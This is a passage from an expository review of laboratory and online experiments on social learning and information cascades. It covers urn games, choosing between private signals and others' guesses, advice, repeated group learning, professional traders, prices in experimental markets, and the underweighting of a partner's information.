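This design charges only for private signals, though, so it can't show whether people prefer them to seeing others' choices. After the first person, the only mistake anyone can make about the purchase is to buy a ball, so any carelessness looks like too much interest in private signals. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, point to an experiment by Çelen and Hyndman (2012) that reversed the prices. The ball was free and participants paid to see other people's choices, and they bought too much of that information as well. Together with the inflated prices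 in the experiment by Çelen, Geng and Li, this suggests that people overpay for information in general.

### A ball or the earlier guesses

Duffy and colleagues made participants choose one of the two sources, so using either meant giving up the other. The 128 participants, mostly students at the University of Edinburgh, played in lines of four and in lines of two with q = 2/3. The first person drew a ball. Everyone after that either drew a ball or saw all the earlier guesses, and then guessed the urn. A correct guess paid £5 in the rounds that counted. Each person took every place in both kinds of line six times, and so chose a source 24 times.

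If nobody makes mistakes, seeing one guess is exactly as useful as seeing a ball, and seeing two guesses is no more useful than seeing one. Both guesses are right 4/9 of the time, and they disagree another 4/9 of the time, in which case the third person has to guess at random. The third person's chance of being right is therefore 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. Three guesses can't tie, and the majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74 percent of the time.

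So if others have even a tiny chance of making an error, the second and third people should draw a ball and the fourth should look at the earlier guesses. The table compares this with what participants did. The fourth column gives the chance of winning by following the earlier guesses, given how participants actually played.

| Place in line | Ball is right | Guesses are right, if nobody errs | Guesses are right, given actual play | Share who chose the guesses |
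|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of two | 66.7% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 27.6% |
| Second of four | 66.7% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 17.2% |
| Third of four | 66.7% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Fourth of four | 66.7% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 83.6% |

Participants chose the right source 70 percent of the time by the equilibrium benchmark, but only 53 percent of the time by the empirical benchmark, under which the ball was the better choice in every case.

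Most people switched to the guesses one place too early. Duffy and colleagues call this *tie neglect*, because people seem to reason that two guesses are better than one ball and forget that the guesses may disagree. A third person who follows the majority, and goes with the first guess when there is a tie, will always name the urn the first person guessed, so the second guess makes no difference, however the second person arrived at it.

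Because the third person often chose to look at the earlier guesses, the guesses became less useful to the fourth. If misuse of information at the observed rate had been the only fault, the three guesses would still have been right 71.5 percent of the time. If people had used their information perfectly but the third person had looked at the guesses as often as observed, the figure would have been 69.7 percent. The two faults together lowered the accuracy of the guesses to just below that of a ball. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the fourth person also shows redundancy neglect, and neglects how often others go against their own information.

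This is harsh on the fourth person, who reduced their chance of winning by only about half a percentage point by looking at the guesses, a loss of 2 pence on a £5 prize. Duffy and colleagues could work out only afterward that the ball was better. The evidence from the third place is stronger. The loss there was also small, about 14 pence, but careless choices would have produced a nearly even split, with slightly more people choosing the ball. A clear majority chose the guesses, and the habit did not fade over the session, even though participants saw both sources at the end of each round.

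The result also bears on why people follow their own ball in the standard game. Refusing to copy AA out of distrust takes a believed error rate of about 24 percent. Someone with that belief would expect the majority of three guesses to be right only 63 percent of the time, and so would also choose the ball as the fourth player. Looking at the guesses makes sense only if the believed error rate is below about 16 percent. So the 84 percent who looked either trusted others reasonably well or preferred three pieces of information to one without considering how good the guesses were.

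Duffy and colleagues share Cavatorta and colleagues' objection to the standard game, and suggest that its design is why people seem to rely too much on their own signals. This is only partly convincing, because choosing to look at others' guesses is different from giving them enough weight when they conflict with one's own ball. No player after the first saw both a ball and others' guesses in this game, so it provides little evidence about how people resolve such a conflict.

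Participants in second place chose the ball 83 percent of the time when two others came after them and 72 percent when nobody did, although their own chances were the same in both cases. Perhaps they wanted to help those who followed, as in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments on altruism, but a line of four may also have seemed more complicated than a pair.

### People who always pick the same source

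Some participants in the 2019 experiment drew a ball almost regardless of their place in line, and others almost always looked at the guesses. Duffy and colleagues call the first group "lone wolves" and the second "herd animals". An experimenter can identify these types only by watching the same person both when drawing a ball is the better choice and when looking at the guesses is, and a line of four offers few chances to do that.

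Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, therefore removed the line. They put 144 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh in groups of nine. In the first period, everyone received a signal that was right 70 percent of the time and guessed the state. The state then either stayed the same or flipped, with a probability everyone knew. In the second period, each person chose to see either a fresh signal about the current state or the other eight people's first-period guesses, and then guessed again.

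If all nine follow their signals in the first period, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. How useful this is later depends on how likely the state is to have changed. If it stays the same with probability p, the old majority is right in the second period with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

which is 82 percent when p = 0.9 and 58 percent when p = 0.6. When p = 0.1, the state usually flips, so the old majority is right only 18 percent of the time, and a person who looks at it and guesses the opposite wins 82 percent of the time. The fresh signal is always right 70 percent of the time.

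| Chance that the state stays the same | Best source | Share who chose it | Share who chose it and used it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Others' guesses, followed | 79% | 76% |
| 60% | Fresh signal | 79% | 74% |
| 10% | Others' guesses, reversed | 79% | 76% |

Each participant played 48 rounds with p = 0.6 and 48 with one of the other two values, and learned after each round what both sources would have told them. On average, participants chose the better source 78.7 percent of the time, and they did not favor either source overall. Those who looked at others' guesses when the state usually flipped went against the majority 96 percent of the time (last row of the table), so most of them were looking for information and had no particular urge to conform.

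People varied widely around the average. Only 31 of the 144 chose the better source every time. Another 28 chose the fresh signal in more than three quarters of their decisions, and 25 chose the guesses that often. Seventeen people chose the same source in all 96 rounds, although the better source changed halfway through the session. They were split almost evenly between the two sources.

| Type | Share of people | Average chance of winning in the second period |
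|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | | 76% |
| No strong lean | 63% | 73% |
| Herd animals | 17% | 69% |
| Lone wolves | 19% | 66% |

Someone who always picks the same source and uses it correctly wins about 70 percent of the time, whichever source it is. Lone wolves won less often because they also went against their own signals more often. Mistrust borne out by experience can't explain their preference for private signals, because people followed their first signals 98 percent of the time. The fresh signal would have been the better choice throughout only if people had followed their first signals less than 77 percent of the time.

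Duffy and colleagues fitted a quantal response model to these choices. It matched the averages well but could not reproduce the two groups at the extremes. If everyone made random errors at the same rate, choices would cluster around one typical pattern, and fewer people would make no mistakes. Duffy and colleagues leave open whether the types reflect a taste for one source or a rule of thumb. Someone who has not worked out that eight old guesses can be more informative than one new signal would make the same choices as someone who dislikes relying on others.

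These types make any single experiment easy to misread. When Duffy and colleagues scored each person's choices separately for each value of p, 48 percent looked perfectly rational, but only 22 percent did when a person had to be right under both values. In the standard urn game, a herd animal who sees AA and copies looks like a Bayesian, while a lone wolf looks biased. Duffy and colleagues reanalyzed the pooled data from earlier experiments person by person and found both types.

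### Advice and actions

The way people receive information from others may matter as much as whether they ask for it. In *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, Boğaçhan Çelen, Shachar Kariv and Andrew Schotter (2010) added advice to the cut-off game that Çelen and Kariv had used to distinguish herds from cascades. Participants could learn from the previous person's choice or from that person's advice about what to choose. The two are equally informative in equilibrium, since a sensible person recommends what they would do themselves.

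Participants were more willing to follow the advice than to copy the choice, and they earned more when advice was available. Distrust of other people's competence doesn't explain this, because a predecessor who misreads their own number will both advise and choose badly, and a person who fears this should discount both. Part of the reluctance to copy must therefore depend on something about watching rather than being told. It may be that people have to work out for themselves what a choice implies, but can skip that step when they receive a recommendation.

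### Twenty rounds with the same group

In all the urn games so far, the round ends once each person has seen the others' guesses. Outside the laboratory, people often watch the same colleagues or neighbors for a long time, while everyone keeps learning. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 606 students at two American universities.

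The computer picks an urn that holds six balls of one color and four of the other, so a drawn ball matches the urn's main color 60 percent of the time. In each round, everyone guesses the main color and then draws a ball. Participants play ten games of 20 rounds each, with a new urn and a new group for each game. One randomly chosen round pays $20 for a right guess and $5 for a wrong one. An on-screen table records everything a participant has seen, so they don't have to remember it.

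The versions differ in what people see about the others in their group. The table's averages for participants come from the paper's regression results, and the Bayesian averages come from the paper's round-by-round benchmarks, so both are approximate. Both exclude the first round, when everyone has to guess without any information.

| What each person saw | Group size | Participants | Right guesses, average | Bayesian average | Bayesian, last round |
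|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own balls | | 80 | 62% | 73% | 81% |
| Own balls and others' guesses | 4 | 76 | 69% | 79% | 86% |
| Own balls and others' guesses | 8 | 136 | 70% | 83% | 90% |
| Everyone's balls | 8 | 82 | 78% | 93% | over 99% |
| Everyone's balls and guesses | 4 | 80 | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| Everyone's balls and guesses | 8 | 152 | 83% | 93% | over 99% |

The most important comparison is between the two versions in which groups of eight saw everyone's balls. Each ball multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of its color, so a Bayesian only has to count which color is ahead. Other people's guesses add no information about the urn, because once the balls are known, a guess of red by someone who has seen the same balls is equally likely whether the urn is red or green. Such a guess has a strength of 1, like a guess inside a cascade.

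Participants who saw these redundant guesses were nevertheless correct about 5 percentage points more often. They also agreed with one another more, with the majority's share of the group about 10 points higher on average.

The reason is that people were bad at counting. In the second round they saw only eight balls, yet about 16 percent failed to name the color that was ahead. Later they saw more than a hundred. Agranov and colleagues call the evidence weak when one color led by 14 balls or fewer. In those cases, people named the leading color 73 percent of the time if they saw only balls and 79 percent if they also saw guesses. But to a Bayesian, this evidence is often overwhelming. A lead of five balls gives odds of about 7.6:1, and a lead of 14 gives odds of almost 300:1.

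Someone who hasn't counted the balls properly can use other people's guesses as evidence of which color leads. If seven others are each right 73 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 91 percent of the time. People's mistakes aren't quite independent, since they look at the same balls and at one another's guesses. Still, when most of a group agreed on one color, that color was right more than 90 percent of the time.

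Participants mostly used the guesses when they needed them. When one color was far ahead, they named it whatever the others did. When the count was close, they followed the others heavily. Agranov and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A person divides the lead of red over green by a power of the number of balls seen, recalls one randomly chosen group member's last guess, and names red with probability

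1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(βS + γA)))

where S is the scaled lead and A is 1 if the recalled guess was red and −1 if it was green. For people who saw both balls and guesses, the estimates are β = 1.27 and γ = 0.65, and the power is 0.63.

If a group of eight has seen 72 balls by the tenth round and red is ahead by 4, the scaled lead is only 0.27. A person who recalls a red guess then names red 73 percent of the time, and a person who recalls a green guess does so 43 percent of the time. If red is ahead by 24, the figures are 94 and 81 percent. The scaling also explains why people give so little weight to long records. A lead of 10 among 100 balls gives odds of 58 to 1, but someone who divides the lead by the square root of the number of balls treats it as no stronger evidence than a single ball.

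A second source of error may be that seven of every eight balls on the screen belonged to other people. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that people respond less to information that others discovered than to information they discovered themselves, even when they see the others' information directly.

The gain from the redundant guesses is less certain than the explanation for it. Only three sessions showed participants everyone's balls without the guesses, and the 5-point difference is significant at the 10 percent level but not the usual 5 percent. All three were online, while half of the sessions with both balls and guesses were in a laboratory. That probably didn't matter much, because the online and laboratory sessions with both gave nearly the same results. The participants who saw only balls also did slightly worse on a short puzzle test, which accounts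 for perhaps a point of the gap.

Agranov and colleagues found that people who relied more on others when the evidence was close were right more often. Among people with low puzzle scores, the half who relied more on others guessed correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the other half. Among high scorers, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. Imitation may not explain all of the difference, since people who pay more attention to others' guesses may also pay more attention to everything else.

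Repeated information helped here but did a lot of damage in Eyster and colleagues' experiment, where people added up numbers four at a time. There, nothing limited how large the totals could get. Here, a person can only name red or green, and gives the others little weight when the balls give clear evidence. Everyone also sees new balls every round, so a group that drifts toward the wrong color keeps seeing more evidence.

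### What repetition does to the benchmark

When people see only one another's guesses and their own balls, the Bayesian solution is much harder to work out than when they guess in a line. In the first round, no one has seen a ball, so the guesses carry no information. In the second round, each person should name the color of their one ball, so the guesses reveal all eight balls. By the third round, each person knows those eight and one more of their own, and should be right 73 percent of the time.

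After that, the guesses reveal much less. Suppose six of the first eight balls were red, so everyone knows that red leads by four. Nobody will prefer green until their own later balls include at least five more green than red, which can't happen before the seventh round. Until then everyone names red, much as in a cascade. A larger group tends to start with a larger lead and so takes longer to reveal anything new.

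But if this agreement is wrong, it doesn't last forever. In a line, each person gets one ball and leaves. If each ball matches the urn's color 60 percent of the time, perfect Bayesians would be right at most about 69 percent of the time, however long the line. In a group that stays together, everyone keeps collecting balls that the others can't see. If the group is wrong, someone's own evidence will eventually be strong enough to make them dissent, and the others will know how strong it must have been. The benchmark therefore keeps rising, reaching 90 percent by round 20 in a group of eight.

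No formula gives these figures, so Agranov and colleagues simulated players who apply Bayes' rule, know that the others do too, and always name the color they think likelier at that moment. The last assumption rules out guessing in order to inform the group. If only the final round paid, players could use the earlier rounds to name whatever ball each had just drawn, and everyone would end up knowing all the balls. Paying for one random round makes this strategy costly, so the best way to play depends on the payment rule. Participants could hardly have worked out this benchmark in their heads, and Agranov and colleagues don't rest their conclusions on it.

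Participants still learned a good deal from others' guesses. Those in groups of eight were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people who saw only their own balls. This was about three quarters of the simulated Bayesians' gain. It was also more than the seven extra balls revealed in the second round could provide, since people who saw guesses did better in round 13 than people alone did in round 20, after seven more balls of their own.

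When people saw only guesses, group size made almost no difference. Groups of eight did less than 1 point better than groups of four, which could easily be chance, and the simulated Bayesians gained only about 4 points from the larger group. Similarly, Harel and colleagues (2021) proved that the speed of learning in this kind of game stays below a fixed limit however many people join, although their theorem concerns the very long run. When people saw the balls as well, groups of eight did 6.5 points better than groups of four, about the same gain as Bayesians would make.

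Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) ran a similar game with only two players. In every period, each player received a new private signal and gave a best guess. The experimenters varied whether both players, one or neither could see the other's guesses. According to Agranov and colleagues, the average quality of the guesses did not differ significantly between these versions.

Because the signals were private, this game is comparable to the version in which people saw their own balls and others' guesses. It doesn't test whether redundant guesses help people who can already see all the evidence. Agranov and colleagues think that group size explains why they found a gain when there was none in the two-player game. Their own data only partly support this, since groups of four did as well as groups of eight, so the benefit would have to appear between two people and four. But a pair does have less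 to gain. With 60 percent balls, a Bayesian's accuracy in the third round is 60 percent alone, 65 percent with one partner, 68 percent in a group of four and 73 percent in a group of eight. If people capture only part of the five-point gain from having a partner, an ordinary experiment could easily miss it.

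## Do the results hold beyond student laboratories?

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was a university student who guessed about urns for a few dollars or pounds. People whose jobs involve watching others' decisions might do better, and anyone might think harder with more money at stake. Most urn games also leave out prices. A share usually gets more expensive as more people buy it, which changes what a later buyer should do.

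### Professional traders

Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in a paper also called *Information Cascades*, ran the urn game with 54 students at the University of Maryland and 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds with either the symmetric urns (q = 2/3) or Anderson and Holt's asymmetric urns, in which a b ball is much stronger evidence than an a ball. Professionals earned $4 for each correct guess, and students earned $1. Exchange officials had advised that about $30 for a half-hour game would match an average trader's earnings on the floor.

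In the table, copying means guessing against one's own ball when the equilibrium benchmark recommends it. The shares of right guesses are approximate because they come from the average earnings in the paper.

| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the equilibrium benchmark | 75% | 81% |
| The same, when the benchmark went against their own ball | 49% | 61% |
| The same, when counting balls gave a different answer | 42% | 49% |
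| Right guesses | 66% | 70% |
| Copying that led to the wrong urn, symmetric urns | 30% | 26% |
| Copying that led to the wrong urn, asymmetric urns | 12% | 25% |

Professionals earned more than students because each correct guess paid them four times as much, but the two groups' shares of correct guesses did not differ significantly.

Professionals departed further from the equilibrium benchmark than students did, partly because they made more mistakes early in the sequence. In the symmetric games played for gains, the first professional guessed against their own ball 8 times out of 45, and the first student 4 times out of 47. These mistakes make early guesses weaker evidence for later players. Using a quantal response model, Alevy and colleagues estimate that a third player who sees AA and draws a b will be right 51 percent of the time if they copy professionals and 59 percent if they copy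 students. Professionals copied in 7 of 13 such cases, and students in all 12. Under the equilibrium benchmark, the professionals' six refusals are mistakes, but under the empirical benchmark, refusing lowered their chance of being right by only about 2 percentage points.

Professionals also seemed to pay more attention to whom they were copying. For each decision in which Bayes' rule favored copying, Alevy and colleagues calculated how often each person ahead had followed Bayes' rule in earlier rounds, and took the lowest rate. When that rate was ten percentage points higher, professionals were about 5 points more likely to copy, while students were about 6 points less likely. Five other measures of these records gave the same result for professionals and no significant effect for students. Professionals also improved during the session. Between the first three rounds and the last three,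 the rate at which they copied and chose the wrong urn fell from 13 to 2 percent, and the rate at which they copied and chose the right one rose from 24 to 46 percent. Students' rates did not change significantly.

This is fairly good evidence that experienced traders judge their sources better, but it rests on about 190 decisions by professionals, who avoided wrong cascades better than students only with the asymmetric urns. Participants never saw the balls others drew, so they could judge a person's record only from that person's guesses and the urn revealed afterward. Some of the traders may have known one another, although that would not explain why they got better over the session. The experiment shows that working on a trading floor doesn't eliminate the reluctance to copy, but it can't show how the same people learn from one another at work, where they know who is trading and prices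 move.

### Thousands of people online

In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) ran a similar game on a German website in 2002 with more than 6,400 participants. Each participant got a private tip instead of a ball and chose between two investments, A and B. They played in three separate lines, usually of 20 people, and earned lottery tickets for prizes of up to 1,000 euros. More than four in ten had a doctorate or were working toward one. A separate group of 267 consultants from the firm McKinsey competed for restaurant vouchers.

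Some of the lines had no prices, which made them urn games with different wording. When A started with a 55 percent chance and tips were right 60 percent of the time, 66 percent of choices matched the equilibrium benchmark. With an even start and tips that were right 66 percent of the time, 78 percent did. Participants followed their own tip about 75 percent of the time, although perfect play would have matched it only about 60 percent of the time. So a very different group of people made the same error as students in laboratories, following their own tips too often.

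In other lines, participants could also see the tips that everyone ahead of them had received, so they only had to combine the evidence. The share of choices that matched the benchmark rose from 66 to 72 percent in the version with 60 percent tips and fell from 78 to 76 percent in the other. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in combining the evidence.

People chose about equally well whether the stakes were higher or lower, with no significant difference. So many people took part that the prize money per person shrank during the experiment. Early participants could expect about 14 euros an hour, while a later group of 1,162 people competed for a single prize of 1,000 euros, an average of less than a euro each. This is reassuring about the use of small payments, but it doesn't show what people would do with their savings.

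Drehmann and colleagues also found little difference between consultants and other participants in a version with prices. Under one wording of the instructions, consultants made the theoretically optimal choice 54 percent of the time and other participants 53 percent. Under the other wording, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. The comparison includes only 15 groups of consultants, so it could miss a modest difference. Consultants also don't trade for a living, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Chicago.

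### Why a price removes the reason to copy

Suppose an asset is worth 100 if the state is A and nothing if it is B, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders take turns and can each buy or sell one unit. If the price is always 50, this is the urn game again, because buying is profitable on average whenever A is more likely than B. A trader who sees two purchases and has a b signal faces odds of 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, or 7:3 for A. The asset's expected value is then 70, so buying it for 50 earns 20 on average.

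Now suppose the price is always 100 times the probability of A, given the earlier trades. After two purchases it is 84. The trader with the b still thinks the asset is worth 70, so the best choice is to sell at 84, for an expected profit of 14. The crowd is still probably right, but the trader can't profit from agreeing with it, because the price already includes the information in the earlier trades.

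| Purchases minus sales | Moving price | Worth to a trader with an a | Worth to a trader with a b | Best trade with a b, price fixed at 50 | Best trade with a b, moving price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 30 | Sell | Sell |
| 1 | 70 | 84 | 50 | Either | Sell |
| 2 | 84 | 93 | 70 | Buy | Sell |
| 3 | 93 | 97 | 84 | Buy | Sell |

After any history, the odds implied by the price are the odds from the earlier trades, and the trader's own signal multiplies them by 7/3 or 3/7. An a signal always makes the asset worth more than its price and a b signal makes it worth less, so everybody should follow their own signal. Every trade then reveals a signal, no cascade starts, and the price approaches the true value, as Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky proved in 1998. A moving price therefore changes the best choice but not what anyone should believe.

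### What people did when prices moved

Cipriani and Guarino (2005), in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, tested this with 216 students in New York and London. Twelve traders took turns buying, selling or doing nothing. In one version the price stayed at 50, in another the experimenter updated it by Bayes' rule, and in a third two participants set it. The table covers the cases where purchases and sales differed by at least two.

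| | Fixed price | Bayesian price | Price set by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own signal disagreed with the crowd** | | | |
| Traded with the crowd | 52% | 12% | 21% |
| Did nothing | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| Followed own signal | 22% | 46% | 45% |
| **Own signal agreed with the crowd** | | | |
| Traded with both | 99% | 63% | 53% |
| Did nothing | 1% | 18% | 23% |
| Traded against both | 0% | 19% | 24% |

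People mostly did not copy others when prices moved, as the theory predicts. But the share of all decisions that matched the benchmark fell from 83 percent with a fixed price to 65 percent with a price updated by Bayes' rule, because people often did nothing or traded against both their own signal and the crowd.

Doing nothing is never the best choice when the price is Bayesian, since a trader always knows something that the price doesn't reflect. But the gain from trading can be small next to the risk. A trader whose signal is a and who buys at 93 earns about 4 on average, but loses 93 if the state is B. People did nothing 16 percent of the time when purchases and sales were nearly level, and 33 percent of the time when the difference was more than three. Cipriani and Guarino doubt that ordinary risk aversion could explain this, and suggest that the size of the possible loss discouraged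 people from trading.

The participants who set prices were also cautious about what a single trade revealed. When purchases and sales were equal, they raised the price by an average of 13 after a purchase, while a Bayesian who trusted the trader would have raised it by 20. This fits the distrust of early guesses in the urn game.

Trading against the crowd was even more common online. In the games with prices, Drehmann and colleagues found that people with a tip for A bought A about 85 percent of the time when it was cheap but only about half the time when it was expensive. They found almost no sign of imitation in these games. The number of identical choices just before a person's turn had no significant effect in three of the four sets of games they tested, and in the fourth the effect came from 7 cases out of 180.

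Trading against the crowd can be sensible if the price is wrong. The computer set prices as if everyone followed their own tip, but people did so only about two thirds of the time. Suppose tips are right 60 percent of the time, A starts at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and A has had three more buyers than B. The computer's price for A is then 8.0. If people follow their tip 65 percent of the time and otherwise go against it, each purchase of A multiplies the odds in A's favor by only 1.13 instead of 1.5. Someone with a tip for A should then value it at about 7.3, so buying B earns about 0.8 on average. In the games where people had to buy either A or B, those who traded against the crowd at prices this extreme earned an average of 0.9. In the games where they could also do nothing, trades against the crowd lost money on average at every price level.

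Distrust of earlier traders can't be the whole explanation. When participants could see everyone's tips and the computer set the price from those tips, they had no reason to think the price was wrong, yet only 65 percent of choices followed the person's own tip. When the computer adjusted prices for the mistakes people were making, the share was 68 to 70 percent.

People ranked differently on the equilibrium and empirical benchmarks because the price was set as if everyone played perfectly. Of the fields of study that Drehmann and colleagues compared, physicists matched the theory most often and psychologists least, but psychologists earned the most and physicists much less. When their tip agreed with an already high price, psychologists went against both 59 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for physicists. Earnings varied so much that the earnings ranking may be partly luck.

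Financial professionals behaved much like students here. Cipriani and Guarino (2008), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, repeated the game with professionals, who seldom copied, although some traded against the crowd. In a second version, copying could be rational because of *event uncertainty*, which means that whoever sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news. The price then moves too slowly, and an informed trader can learn more from the earlier trades than the price reflects. They report that professionals copied more in this version, but less than the theory predicts, and stopped trading against the crowd. Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, built a market in which some traders ought to copy and others ought to trade against the crowd. These traders accounted for much of both kinds of behavior, so people seem to notice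 when copying is profitable.

All this assumes that the price reflects what earlier trades revealed. In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) let eight traders set prices by making bids and offers over nine periods. Before each period after the first, one trader privately received a signal about the asset's value. Prices quickly settled at a level that differed from session to session and was unrelated to the signals. Giving each signal to two traders changed nothing, but some of the information reached the price when four traders saw each signal. The Bayesian price is a useful benchmark, but a real market may therefore not produce it. Many everyday choices, such as which doctor to see or which restaurant to enter, have no price that moves with each customer, so the ordinary urn game is the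 better model for those.

### When people can see the evidence itself

In most of these games, a person sees what others did and must infer what they knew. Conlon and colleagues removed that step. They recruited 500 people from low- and middle-income neighborhoods of Chennai, India, who averaged just under eight years of schooling. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, a number between 4 and 16. An exact guess paid 105 rupees, nearly a third of an average day's earnings, and the payment fell by 15 rupees for each ball the guess was off.

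Participants could learn from two sets of draws, each of one, five or nine balls. In some rounds a participant drew both sets, and in others a partner drew the second set. The two partners split the payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither gained by hiding information.

The table shows how much the final guess rose with each extra red ball in the second set, counting red balls minus white ones. A Bayesian's guess would rise by about 0.72.

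| How participants learned the second set | Rise in guess per extra red ball | Signal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drew it themselves | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Talked to the partner who drew it | 0.24 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Heard it from the experimenter | 0.07 | 0 |
| Heard it from the experimenter, then talked to the partner | 0.28 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

People who heard exactly what their partner had drawn barely changed their guesses. The order of the draws doesn't explain this, because people gave more weight to their own second set than to their own first set, which had a weight of 0.92. This neglect cost them money. Each extra ball they drew themselves added 3.31 rupees to their expected earnings, while each extra ball a partner drew added only 0.57 rupees in the rounds with a discussion.

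Underweighting a partner's draws is a different error from misreading other people's guesses. A ball is equally informative whoever draws it, so doubts about a partner's reasoning, failure to notice copying, and generosity toward later players give no reason to treat a partner's draws differently from one's own. In one kind of round, the experimenter told participants their partner's guess and how many balls it was based on, instead of the draws. Participants gave this information about as little weight as the partner's draws.

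Participants might still have doubted what the experimenter or their partner told them. In a second experiment with 292 adults in the same setting, some participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws. These participants still responded 41 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own.

A third experiment, run online with 4,489 people in the UK and the US, randomized whose draws came first. The gap shrank to 17 percent. Neither doubling the stakes nor showing both people's draws with identical animations reduced it. Most participants were unaware of the bias. In a survey afterward, 77 percent said they had treated the two sets of draws the same, but these people responded 15 percent less to their partner's draws.

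Both populations err in the same direction, but the size of the error differs greatly. The online participants had more schooling, but they also did a different version of the task, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The gap is hard to compare with Foroughifar's finding that people treated a neighbor's ball and their own about the same when they could see both the ball and the neighbor's guess. An ordinary laboratory experiment could miss a gap of 17 percent.

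Online participants usually clicked a button to make their own draws, while their partner's draws simply appeared. When their own draws also appeared without a click, the gap fell to 4 percent, which could be due to chance. The act of drawing may therefore explain some of the own-signal overweighting in the many urn games where participants reach into a bag or click on a ball to get their own signal, then read other people's guesses off a board or screen. Conlon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed Drehmann and colleagues' games with visible tips. Given the same total number of tips for A and for B, people were more likely to choose A if their own tip was for A. However, those participants got their own tip last, so they may just have given more weight to the most recent tip.

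Outside the laboratory, finding something out for oneself often takes much more effort than a click, so this bias may matter more there. But the partners in these experiments were strangers, and their discussions lasted 48 seconds on average. In *Learning in the Household*, a companion study with married couples in Chennai, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2021) found that husbands responded less than half as much to information their wives had discovered as to information they had discovered themselves, even when they knew exactly what their wives had found. Wives gave both kinds of information equal weight. When paired with strangers, both men and women heavily discounted the other person's information, so experiments with strangers are a poor guide to how much people learn from their own families.
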